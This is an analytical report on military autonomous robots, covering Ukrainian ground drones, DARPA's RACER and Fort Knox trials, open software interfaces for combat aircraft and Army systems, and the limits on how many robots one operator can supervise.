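Rivero describes engineering workshops of ten to twelve people inside brigades' unmanned-systems battalions. The engineers modify each new robot for the local terrain as soon as it arrives. Later they repair damage, make spare parts, and change radio frequencies and software settings when Russian jamming changes. Operators can tell the engineers in person what went wrong. Rivero contrasts this with the American practice in Iraq and Afghanistan, where bomb-disposal teams shipped broken robots back to manufacturers in Massachusetts.

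Manufacturers also learn from what soldiers order. Units can exchange mission points for equipment on the online marketplace Brave1 Market. By late August 2026 they had ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots there, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). A maker whose robots get stuck in mud should lose orders to one of the more than 200 other Ukrainian manufacturers. The ministry still does much of the buying centrally, and signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in the same period.

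This system improves a robot quickly, but it works best on faults that soldiers can see. A driver notices a snapped track or a weak radio at once. However, a recognition program that misses one kind of hazard in a hundred could complete many missions before anyone noticed, and the points would not show the fault. Two robots of the same model may also behave differently because their frequencies and settings are changed often.

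### Learning which ground is passable

DARPA began its off-road programme, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), to remove the driver altogether. According to DARPA's *RACER* programme page, the agency wanted to develop new driving algorithms rather than vehicles or sensors. The minimum goal was to match a human driver's speed off-road.

Open country lacks the lane markings, kerbs and detailed maps that self-driving cars can usually use in cities, and the main difficulty is telling which objects matter. Lidar measures where a surface is but not how hard it is, so tall grass and a boulder can both return a cluster of points half a metre above the ground. The vehicle can drive through the grass, but the boulder could break an axle. Software that treated every raised shape as an obstacle would stop for both. A ditch may be harder still to detect, since from a low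 angle it can look like a small gap in the data.

RACER relied on machine learning because engineers would have had to write too many rules to cover each kind of plant, stone and slope. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) introduces the three research teams, from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington. DARPA supplied the vehicles, which recorded about four terabytes of sensor data an hour.

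Engineers often label such data using measurements from the ride itself. The computer stores camera images and laser measurements of the ground ahead, then records how much the vehicle shakes, tilts or slips when it crosses that ground a few seconds later. After many hours of driving, a program can learn to predict a rough ride from the appearance of the ground. However, sensible drivers avoid cliffs and deep ditches, so the program gets few examples of the worst hazards. People can mark these by hand in recorded images, or engineers can create them in simulation. DARPA (2020) included simulation among the programme's goals from the start.

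The software also has to judge ground it can't yet see. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) compares this to a person driving over a gentle hill, who expects the road to continue on the other side, but slows down on seeing traffic cones and a badly parked car. A simple way to build such caution into a planner is to give each possible path a total cost:

$$J = \sum_i \left(\hat{c}_i + \lambda\,\sigma_i\right)$$

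The path crosses patches of ground numbered $i$. For each patch, $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted difficulty and $\sigma_i$ is the program's uncertainty about that prediction. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. With a high $\lambda$, the vehicle detours around a dark spot that might be a hole, while with a low one it drives straight through, which saves time if the spot is only a shadow. No value of $\lambda$ removes the risk, because a prediction can be wrong even when $\sigma_i$ is low.

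Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said that engineers could retrain the perception model for a new environment in a day, compared with weeks for earlier systems. This helps an army that moves between deserts and forests. But because the model needs retraining for new environments, good results in one landscape are weak evidence about performance in another until engineers have retrained the model on new data.

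### Speeds and interventions

The fullest public figures come from the third RACER experiment, in March 2023 at Fort Irwin in the Californian desert. DARPA (2023) reports that 12 vehicles covered 246 miles (396 kilometres) in 24.6 hours on the course. That is an average of 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour. HSToday adds that the teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of about four to 11 miles each and reached about 25 miles (40 kilometres) an hour.

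These speeds do not show whether the software matched a human driver, because that depends on how fast a person would drive the same courses. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* states that the vehicles now move off-road at least as fast as any human driver could, but DARPA's programme page gives human speed only as a goal.

Interventions matter as much as speed, because a vehicle that averages 16 kilometres an hour but needs rescuing twice an hour still needs someone watching it. Young said that the teams had increased their speeds while interacting less with the vehicles during runs. This shows progress, but without the number of interventions per kilometre, it doesn't show how far a commander could let a vehicle go unattended. The aims of the second phase included longer courses with fewer interventions, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA RACER robotic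 vehicle programme approaches its second phase*.

### From a light buggy to a minefield

The first RACER vehicles were two-ton wheeled machines based on a Polaris off-road buggy. In the second phase DARPA added the RACER Heavy Platform. *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (DARPA, 2024) describes it as a 12-ton tracked vehicle 20 feet (six metres) long.

Engineers can reuse much of the perception software, because a rock looks the same through similar sensors on either vehicle. But the heavy vehicle can crush a bush that would stop the buggy, and it needs a wider gap between trees and more room to stop. Unlike the buggy, it steers by running one track faster than the other. Engineers therefore have to revise what counts as passable and how the controller turns a path into movement.

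Young told Janes that the team also had to adjust the control settings for a trailer, so that neither it nor the vehicle would flip over. DARPA says users can now apply the software to any vehicle with suitable sensors. That fairly describes the design, but someone still has to tune and test each combination.

The trailer was for a demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025. The Army's 36th Engineer Brigade paired the heavy vehicle with a rocket that throws a line of explosives across a minefield to clear a lane. Engineers who do this from a crewed vehicle have to approach the mines under fire. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* says soldiers directed the vehicles at Fort Hood mainly by assigning them a GPS position. DARPA says the software can also drive without GPS, though its position estimate would then drift, making an assigned position harder to reach.

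In November 2025 soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, playing the enemy in a live exercise, sent the lighter vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Young said a robot could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. One sergeant in the exercise said the system worked "very well for what we need it to". A favourable opinion in a DARPA publication is some evidence that the system is useful, but it does not show how often the system fails.

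RACER's research has also moved into companies. Field AI grew out of work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Overland AI, which makes the Spark kit, came out of the University of Washington. Army scientists had invited the roboticist Byron Boots to apply university research to military vehicles, according to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy*.

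Overland AI is one of four companies in the U.S. Army's Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability programme, along with Caterpillar, Forterra and IDV USA. The Army wants prototypes that can open a path through minefields and other obstacles under enemy observation and fire, with the operator out of sight of the machine. It chose the companies in July 2026 and plans an assessment for early 2027.

The Army is also looking for robots to carry supplies to front-line infantry, the main job of Ukraine's fleet. It has named six companies for this project, again including Overland AI and Forterra. American machines may be harder to replace when lost. Croxton (2026) observes in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many are more complicated than the expendable robots Kyiv buys. Small Wars Journal puts the price of the robot that held the junction for 45 days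 at between $10,000 and $30,000. A Ukrainian unit can lose six such robots to save one soldier, which would be impossible for a unit with only two or three expensive ones.

### The Fort Knox trial

On 15 October 2026, DARPA combined autonomous driving with a search for targets in a trial of four RACER vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. US European Command had asked for the trial to find out whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of American troops, according to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026). The most detailed account is OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish newspaper article based on the Army's own report.

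It began with a simulated threat warning drawn from satellite images. The operator assigned the mission to the vehicles, which needed only a grid marked over a passable corridor as their route. They then drove using their own sensors.

The lead vehicle drove up a track while the other three waited. It carried a drone in a closed box. The drone could fly ahead to look at a target or attack it with explosives. Halfway up a hill, the software detected a possible target and the vehicle stopped for orders. Two of the waiting vehicles then moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket hit a target on a nearby hill, about 275 metres away. The last vehicle came forward as the lead vehicle reached the crest.

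Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that the vehicles' movement, detection and tracking were autonomous. The operator received a cropped image of each detection and decided how to respond. Gregory said the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", so the operator was in the loop for firing. Operators also watched the vehicles' movements and communications from a control room, but the software controlled the driving and selected which objects to report.

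The trial showed that the parts could work together, from the satellite image to the strike, which the team had not tried before. It didn't show how reliably they work, as DARPA and the Army have published no hit rates, counts of missed targets or response times. The organisers had also placed a simulated target there to be found, so the trial didn't test what would happen if a target surrendered or was parked beside a school.

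Searching real country is harder mainly because it contains more things that are not targets. Suppose an area holds $T$ enemy vehicles and $N$ other objects that the software might mistake for them. If the software reports a share $d$ of the enemy vehicles and a share $f$ of the other objects, the proportion of its reports that are correct is

$$p = \frac{dT}{dT + fN}$$

With invented but plausible values, software might report 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and 5 per cent of other objects. On a range with ten enemy vehicles and ten other objects, about 95 per cent of its reports would be correct. In a farming district with ten enemy vehicles and 200 tractors, vans and wrecks, the same software with the same error rates would report nine enemy vehicles and ten harmless objects, so more than half of the images sent to the operator would show the wrong thing.

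### What reaches the operator

Gregory described the operator as having full control over what to do with what the robots see. This is accurate, but the operator does not control what the robots detect in the first place. The operator can reject a false report but cannot respond to a vehicle or a group of children that the software never reports.

The cropped image may matter more. Cropping saves bandwidth and directs attention to the suspected target, but it can also remove facts on which a lawful decision depends. A truck that fills the picture might be parked outside a clinic. Article 36 wanted operators to know about the target area and why the system had suggested a target, and a close-up shows neither. The image also implies a judgement, because the software sent it after finding a match. This invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.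 The bias is likely to be strongest when the software is usually right, because the operator then gets little practice in disagreeing with it.

Movement also affects the decision. When the lead vehicle stopped halfway up a hill, its position determined the angle and distance from which the operator saw the target. In combat, the vehicle might also be exposed there, forcing a commander to choose quickly between firing, withdrawing and losing an expensive machine.

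There is also a good case for letting the robot choose where to stand and what to report. Commanders have always depended on scouts, who make the same choices and may be frightened or exhausted. A robot can wait at a risk that no commander would accept for a person, which gives the operator time to send a drone for a second look. Remote control does not guarantee a better view either. A Ukrainian driver trying to keep a robot out of a ditch using blurred video may notice less than an operator who is free to study one sharp image.

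Autonomous movement and detection affect the decision to fire, but they do not necessarily make it worse. Much depends on whether the operator can widen the view, see the objects that the software dismissed and move the robot before deciding. An operator who can only approve or reject a close-up is formally in the loop but has left much of the judgement to the software.

Soldiers could test this directly. DARPA planned another trial for December 2026 to gather their opinions, but no result had appeared by 5 December. Opinions alone would not reveal automation bias, because people who have it don't usually notice it. A more useful trial would place civilian vehicles among the targets, show some soldiers cropped images and others the full video, and count how often each group approved a strike on a civilian vehicle.

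## Control software built to move between different machines

When DARPA moved RACER's driving software from a buggy to a tracked vehicle, engineers had to revise the parts that depended on how the vehicle moves. The US Air Force wants to make such transfers routine for uncrewed jets, so that it can buy an aircraft from one company and the software that directs its missions from another. The US Army wants sensors, weapons and robots from rival makers to exchange data, which, like the Air Force's plan, requires open interfaces.

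### What crosses the interface

An open interface separates mission software from the machine's own control software. The mission software selects the machine's next task, such as searching a valley or returning to base, and the control software carries it out. The two exchange messages in a published format, so a company can write one without seeing the other's code.

Some messages describe the machine's position, speed and health, including faults such as a failed sensor. Others carry commands, such as flying to a certain point at a certain height. The two sides also need to exchange limits. Mission software needs data on how tightly the machine can turn, and the operator may set a boundary that the machine must not cross.

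Clearpath Robotics' *Autonomy API*, a civilian example, lists the messages that the company's navigation software for outdoor robots sends, including the robot's position, speed and mode (neutral, manual or autonomous). Without knowing how the robot navigates, another company could use these messages to build a screen that warns an operator when the robot leaves autonomous mode.

The Air Force's version is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) makes the aircraft's manufacturer responsible for "flight autonomy", the basic functions that keep the aircraft flying safely. A different company can supply "mission autonomy", which handles tactics. When a person orders a take-off, the mission software passes the order to the flight software, which carries it out. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*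 reports that one contractor, Merlin Labs, is working on how aircraft under A-GRA should detect faults, recover from failures and adapt their missions.

Safety limits stay in the flight software. David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft company, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that engineers put limits on the commands and scale them with the aircraft's speed. If the mission software orders a turn that would overstress the wings, the flight software should make a gentler one. These limits would not prevent the aircraft from following a command that is safe to fly but wrong, such as an approach to the wrong building.

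### Why the government wants to own it

Without a common interface, engineers have to adapt each program to each aircraft. Six programs and ten aircraft would need 60 adaptations. With a common interface, makers adapt each program and each aircraft to the standard once, for a total of 16 adaptations. The real saving is smaller, because engineers still have to test and tune every combination they intend to use.

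Owning the interface also makes it easier for a government to change suppliers. If only the manufacturer can alter an aircraft's software, the government has to accept its price and schedule for every update. The Air Force calls this dependence "vendor lock". On 28 July 2026 it published the A-GRA standard for other companies to use (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).

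The Air Force now buys its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in this way. It wants to send these uncrewed jets into combat alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it ordered the aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril, and set up a separate pool of six software suppliers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets out the terms. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI receive money to compete for an initial six months. The Air Force will then narrow the field to one or two companies for another six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, and plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators the combat capability they need, and for six years it can order licences from any company in the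 pool.

The competition is still not fully equal, because Anduril and General Atomics build the aircraft and also belong to the software pool. Under A-GRA, the aircraft's manufacturer integrates the mission software, so Shield AI has to work through Anduril, a direct rival, to get its program onto Anduril's jet. A common interface limits the power this gives Anduril, but Anduril's engineers still know the aircraft better than anyone else.

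### Whose software flew which aircraft

The first CCA prototypes were General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. In early February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a mission program from Collins Aerospace. It followed commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026).

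The YFQ-44A flew with two control programs in a single flight on 24 February. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the jet took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over for several test tasks. Anduril then switched to its own program, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the aircraft landed. At the time, the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of CCAs, but four months later it chose Lattice as one of the three funded competitors. This supports the Air Force's argument that a common interface keeps the competition open to companies that are not already in it.

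Engineers have made similar switches on other aircraft. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) mentions a switch between Hivemind and a government-owned program on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the public page for the standard, describes a flight of Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ in which Hivemind flew patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres, then handed control back to Northrop's program.

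The same page lists Sidekick and Hivemind as each having flown both CCA prototypes, which is doubtful. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that Hivemind flew the General Atomics prototype in simulation, and that the Air Force had paired Hivemind with Anduril for real flights. Simulated flights are weaker evidence. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, told the magazine that differences in wind, humidity and other air data make it very difficult to move from simulation to the physical world.

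How long a swap takes depends on what people count. The February switch happened without a landing, but both programs were ready to run on the aircraft, and Anduril had already spent several months integrating Hivemind. Open Arsenal says swaps generally take "hours rather than months". The best support for this is an Air Force colonel's statement, quoted by Taylor (2025) in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, that replacing an operator's interface once took four months and now takes under five hours. However, that was in a laboratory and involved the operator's screen and controls, not the program that directs the aircraft. Bradley said that Shield AI needs weeks to integrate Hivemind with a new aircraft. Weeks or months is therefore a more realistic estimate for a first installation.

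The early flights tested only basic skills. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, compared the software to a student pilot who has to show they can stay in their assigned space and avoid other aircraft. Later tests were harder. In its first live-fire test, the Anduril jet launched an inert missile at a simulated target (Military Times, *Vengeance and Fury*, 2026). According to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), Lattice received the target data and a human operator authorised the strike. In November 2026, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

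These tests build on earlier work with the X-62A, a modified F-16 in which the Air Force and DARPA tested machine-learning pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* explains that safety pilots on board could disconnect the software independently. Fortune (2024) reported that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft in May 2024 and said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had made 27 intercepts of a real jet over eight flights, using data from an onboard sensor (*Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). Integration and ground testing had taken three months, which the company presented as fast. A CCA has no cockpit, so its flight software and a distant operator have to provide the protection that safety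 pilots gave the X-62A.

Swapping software can also weaken the operator's control, because two programs can accept the same order through the same interface and carry it out differently. If a fighter pilot orders a CCA to investigate an unknown aircraft, one program might approach from behind and wait, while another flies straight at the aircraft and provokes it to shoot. Jensen has said that the mission programs are neither the same nor completely equal, and wants pilots to be able to ask the software after a flight why it acted as it did. That capability is still in development, and until pilots have it, each swap or large update makes some of what they have learned about the CCA's behavior out of date.

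### Operation Jailbreak

The Air Force wrote its interface before ordering production aircraft, but the Army already owned thousands of machines that could not exchange data, some with designs from the 1980s. In May 2026 the Army brought companies to Fort Carson, Colorado, for Operation Jailbreak, an event to open up these systems. About 600 people and more than 50 companies took part, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). By the end of May they had opened the interfaces of more than 74 "capabilities", a broad term that can cover weapons, sensors and command software. The U.S. Army's *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems* (2026) gives the dates as 1–19 May, but some engineers were still connecting systems on 6 June.

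The participants concentrated on air defence because Iranian attack drones were threatening American troops in the Middle East. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said its soldiers often had to gather information by hand from eight or nine screens. If a radar and an interceptor come from different makers and cannot communicate, a soldier has to read a drone's position on one screen and enter it on another. Connecting the radar to the interceptor saves time and prevents typing errors.

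DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) reports that participating companies had to pay their own costs, send engineers rather than salespeople, and show their interfaces to the Army and to competitors. They did not have to reveal how their products work internally. A radar maker, for example, could publish the format in which its radar reports a drone's position while keeping its detection method secret. Some companies still worried about their intellectual property. DefenseScoop asked how the Army would stop participants from taking one another's ideas, but an Army spokesperson did not answer in time.

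Miller blamed the Army as well as the companies for the old problem of closed systems. The military was often the only customer and rarely demanded that systems connect, so manufacturers had little reason to make them open. Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, said future contracts would require documented interfaces. That requirement may matter more than the event at Fort Carson, because companies came voluntarily and could lose interest once the publicity fades.

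Crow Industries (2026), a robot manufacturer, announced that it had connected its Fenris ground robots to the Army's basic command platform "in a single weekend". Its engineers wrote and tested software that let an operator see a Fenris beside other vehicles on the shared display and send it orders from there, without using Crow's own screen. This is useful and may well have taken a weekend, but it is a much smaller job than replacing the software that drives a robot. The company did not claim that another firm's autonomy stack had driven the Fenris, or that soldiers had tested the connection under jamming.

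Engineers also linked the Army's software for chemical, biological and nuclear warnings to an air-defence version of Lattice (Danfelt (2026), in *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak*). A commander could in principle see a predicted gas cloud on the same screen as incoming drones. This link, too, transfers information and leaves the choice of response to the commander.

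Engineers tested the connections on the Army's network at Fort Carson. The Army planned more rigorous testing at laboratories in Huntsville, Alabama, and Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. But officials told DefenseScoop in late May that some of the connected systems had already gone to the Middle East, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wanted most of the updates there within 30 days. The Army seems to have put some connections into use before it finished testing them. Early use is easier to defend for a link that shows a radar track to a soldier than for one that lets software direct an interceptor.

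### From prototype to unit

Getting a connected robot to soldiers still requires funding, testing, crew training and maintenance. The Pentagon is redesigning this process through Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

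National Law Review outlines how the work may be divided for now. If a company had a navigation kit that could drive several kinds of truck, a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems would oversee its technical development and early tests. A joint task force would then try it in realistic operations, train troops and help deploy it. The Army or Marine Corps would still pay for most of the purchase. The office is also designing a faster buying process in which operators, developers and manufacturers work together, much as Ukrainian units do with their workshops and suppliers.

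Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set the deadlines. The project team had until 4 December to send instructions to the armed forces, including instructions on careers in robotics. It has until 31 December to consult Congress about special purchasing powers and until 7 January 2027 to propose a commander. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

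Sources disagree on how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. National Law Review holds that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as happened with US Space Command in 2019. Even if the president can do this, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and a separate budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The memo states that if Congress passes no such legislation, Hegseth can delegate the department's existing powers. The command could then open on time, but with little money of its own.

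The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would authorise a similar command with narrower purchasing powers, while the House version has no matching provision. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for including the command in the final bill is weak and that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubt. The Senate text would also give the command authority over operational testing. This could speed up trials, but it would give an organisation under pressure to field robots quickly a say in whether they are ready.

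Without waiting for Congress, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October 2026 and gave one executive central authority over buying autonomous systems. The order calls for faster fielding of autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028 (which begins in October 2027), including combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance robots and machines for breaching obstacles. These machines are very different, so the Army will have strong reasons to reuse software among them.

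### Why connection does not prove safe behaviour

Software can exchange every message correctly with a new machine and still misjudge how the machine will behave. Braking is the simplest case. A vehicle's stopping distance is roughly

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay between the order to stop and the start of braking, and $a$ is how quickly it slows down. Take a buggy travelling at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour). If it starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows by 5 metres per second each second, it stops in 12 metres. A loaded truck that takes 0.5 seconds to respond and slows half as quickly needs 25 metres. If the software still uses the buggy's figures and orders the truck to stop 12 metres before a person, the truck will hit the person at about 29 kilometres an hour. The interface will have worked perfectly.

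Moving a camera can cause a similar error. On flat ground, software can estimate the distance to a rock from how far below the horizon the rock appears, but it needs the camera's height to do so. If the software is set for a height of two metres and the camera on the new vehicle is one metre up, it will estimate that a rock 10 metres away is 20 metres away. Lidar would help because it measures distance directly, though the software still needs the sensor's position on the vehicle.

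Radio delay affects the human operator most. The armed patrol robot with a ten-second veto gives its guard the full ten seconds only if the link is instant. If the same software moves to a machine whose link has a two-second delay in each direction, the guard has six seconds to look at the picture and object, which is 40 per cent less time under the same rule about human control.

Designers can reduce these errors by making each host machine report its braking distance, sensor positions and delays through the interface. The mission software could then adjust its plans, and engineers would know which values to test again after moving the software to another machine. But these values change with mud, cargo and worn brakes, and the host's own software can get them wrong.

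General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026, when the jet crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt, and flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software. The fault was below the interface, in the flight software that is supposed to keep the aircraft safe whatever mission software it carries. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* states that separating mission software from flight software allows mission updates "without impacting airworthiness", but this holds only if the flight software is sound. Alexander told Trimble that General Atomics' standard autopilot had logged 9.3 million flight hours on aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard, while the new one, built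 for a jet that makes fighter-like turns, had made only about 43 flights.

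## One operator directing many robots

A soldier can study only one robot at a time, even if an open interface puts ten robots from different makers on one screen. Armies want such screens because remote driving takes one person per robot, and Ukraine's missions in October would have kept about 127 drivers busy around the clock. Retired Army leaders Rowland and Hester argue, according to Military Times, that a brigade cannot use autonomous machines in large numbers if each needs a soldier's continuous control. They expect soldiers to move from operating one machine to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole formations by assigning them missions.

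### The arithmetic of attention

"Fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. A simple estimate uses interaction time ($IT$), which is how long the operator spends on a robot each time it needs attention, and neglect time ($NT$), which is how long the robot then works acceptably without attention.

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

If each robot can run unattended for 90 seconds after 30 seconds of attention, one operator can direct four robots, a fan-out of (90 + 30) / 30. The operator spends 30 seconds on each of the other three robots and returns to the first just as its 90 seconds run out.

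That schedule has no slack. If the operator needs ten seconds to recall what each robot was doing, every visit takes 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to three. Better driving software raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time, and a clearer screen raises it by shortening interaction time. An army can also raise it by accepting less careful supervision. By the same formula, an operator who gives each robot only a ten-second glance can cover ten robots, and the fan-out figure would not show that the supervision had become worse.

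Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) stress in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots one operator can direct depends on the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. A robot might run for ten minutes without help on an empty road but need help every few seconds in a village.

Decisions to use force are harder to fit into such a schedule. Suppose ten armed robots each send a request for a strike decision every two minutes, and each decision takes 20 seconds. The operator can answer only six of the ten requests in that time, so four are left over. After ten minutes, 20 requests are waiting, and a new one would have to wait almost seven minutes. To keep up, the operator would have to cut each decision from 20 seconds to 12, and hurried approval makes automation bias more likely.

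Even a workload that fits on average produces queues, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time $S$, the average wait before the operator starts on one is

$$W = \frac{\rho S}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up. Three of these robots fill half the operator's time, and a request waits ten seconds on average. Five robots fill 83 per cent of it, and the average wait rises to 50 seconds. In that time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 550 metres, and an attack drone could finish the whole last stretch of its flight.

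Real requests would probably cluster more than this formula assumes, since one enemy column could trigger requests from several robots at once. Someone also has to decide the order in which the operator sees them. If software does this, it influences how much time the operator has to examine each target.

### A swarm of 100 robots in a mock town

The most detailed evidence on very large groups comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of small air and ground robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one team at the programme's final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

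The team's swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of a mock town. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software could select nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Each vehicle then planned its own route. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. On the main test days, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

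Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, along with a microphone and a noise meter. Every five seconds, a program turned the readings into a score out of 100 and classed scores of 60 or more as overload. The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent, which amounts to about half an hour out of 17 hours.

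Some periods were harder than the average. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once, and many blocked one another. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was working out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the supervision of aircraft teams, gives more weight to these repeated overloads than to the low total. That is the better reading for armed robots, because several strike requests are likely to arrive when many things are going wrong at once.

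The 3 per cent is a rough figure. It comes from two commanders who had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The researchers estimated visual workload with a model because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. Stress also seems to have raised the scores based on heart rate and breathing. These errors shift the figure in different directions, so their net effect is hard to judge.

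The commander also relied on other people, who swapped batteries, watched for accidents, ran the computer that passed on the commands, and walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. Counting only the commander would greatly underestimate the staff an army needed. On one windy day, the mobile network failed, and its repeated restarts kept almost the whole swarm on the ground for about an hour and a half.

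Most importantly, the exercise did not test judgement about targets. Printed tags represented hostile fighters and non-combatants. A robot's camera read the code on each tag and the system looked up its meaning in a table, so the commander never had to decide whether a person was holding a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues measured the effort of managing a swarm, but their results do not show how many decisions to use force one person could make well.

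Other DARPA trials suggest that a supervisor who is busy keeping robots moving has less time to catch their mistakes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes an underground exploration contest that allowed each team one human supervisor. One team had planned for that person to do very little, but in its first field deployment the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew.

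### Losing track when the number changes

Swarms also change size during a mission, as drones crash, run out of power or join from another unit. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect on people by showing 34 online recruits seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to report its colour and then rate the effort from one to seven.

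Changing the number of drones by two between clips had little effect on accuracy. When the number increased by eight or more, people did worse than those who had already been watching a swarm of the larger size. After small reductions, people still reported a high workload, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger swarm.

The task was deliberately artificial, since software can report a missing drone. But the results suggest that controlling 20 drones is a different job for an operator who started with 20 than for one who has just taken over 12 of them from a colleague. A unit could make the sudden increase easier to manage by handing drones over in small groups, though in combat it may not have that choice.

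### Soldiers in a simulated formation

The US Army Research Laboratory has tested a smaller mixed force with soldiers instead of developers. According to Military Times, a 30 September 2026 study had 13 soldiers operate an air and ground formation in a two-week simulation. The formation consisted of one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft of the type the Army plans to replace its helicopters with, and a shared supply of small drones that the larger machines could launch. People controlled the opposing force, so it could adapt.

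The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate. They rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex. This is encouraging for teams that mix crewed and uncrewed machines. But the soldiers outnumbered the main vehicles and aircraft, so the study provides little evidence about one person directing many robots. It also took place in a simulation, which can leave out much of the dust, fatigue and fear of real operations.

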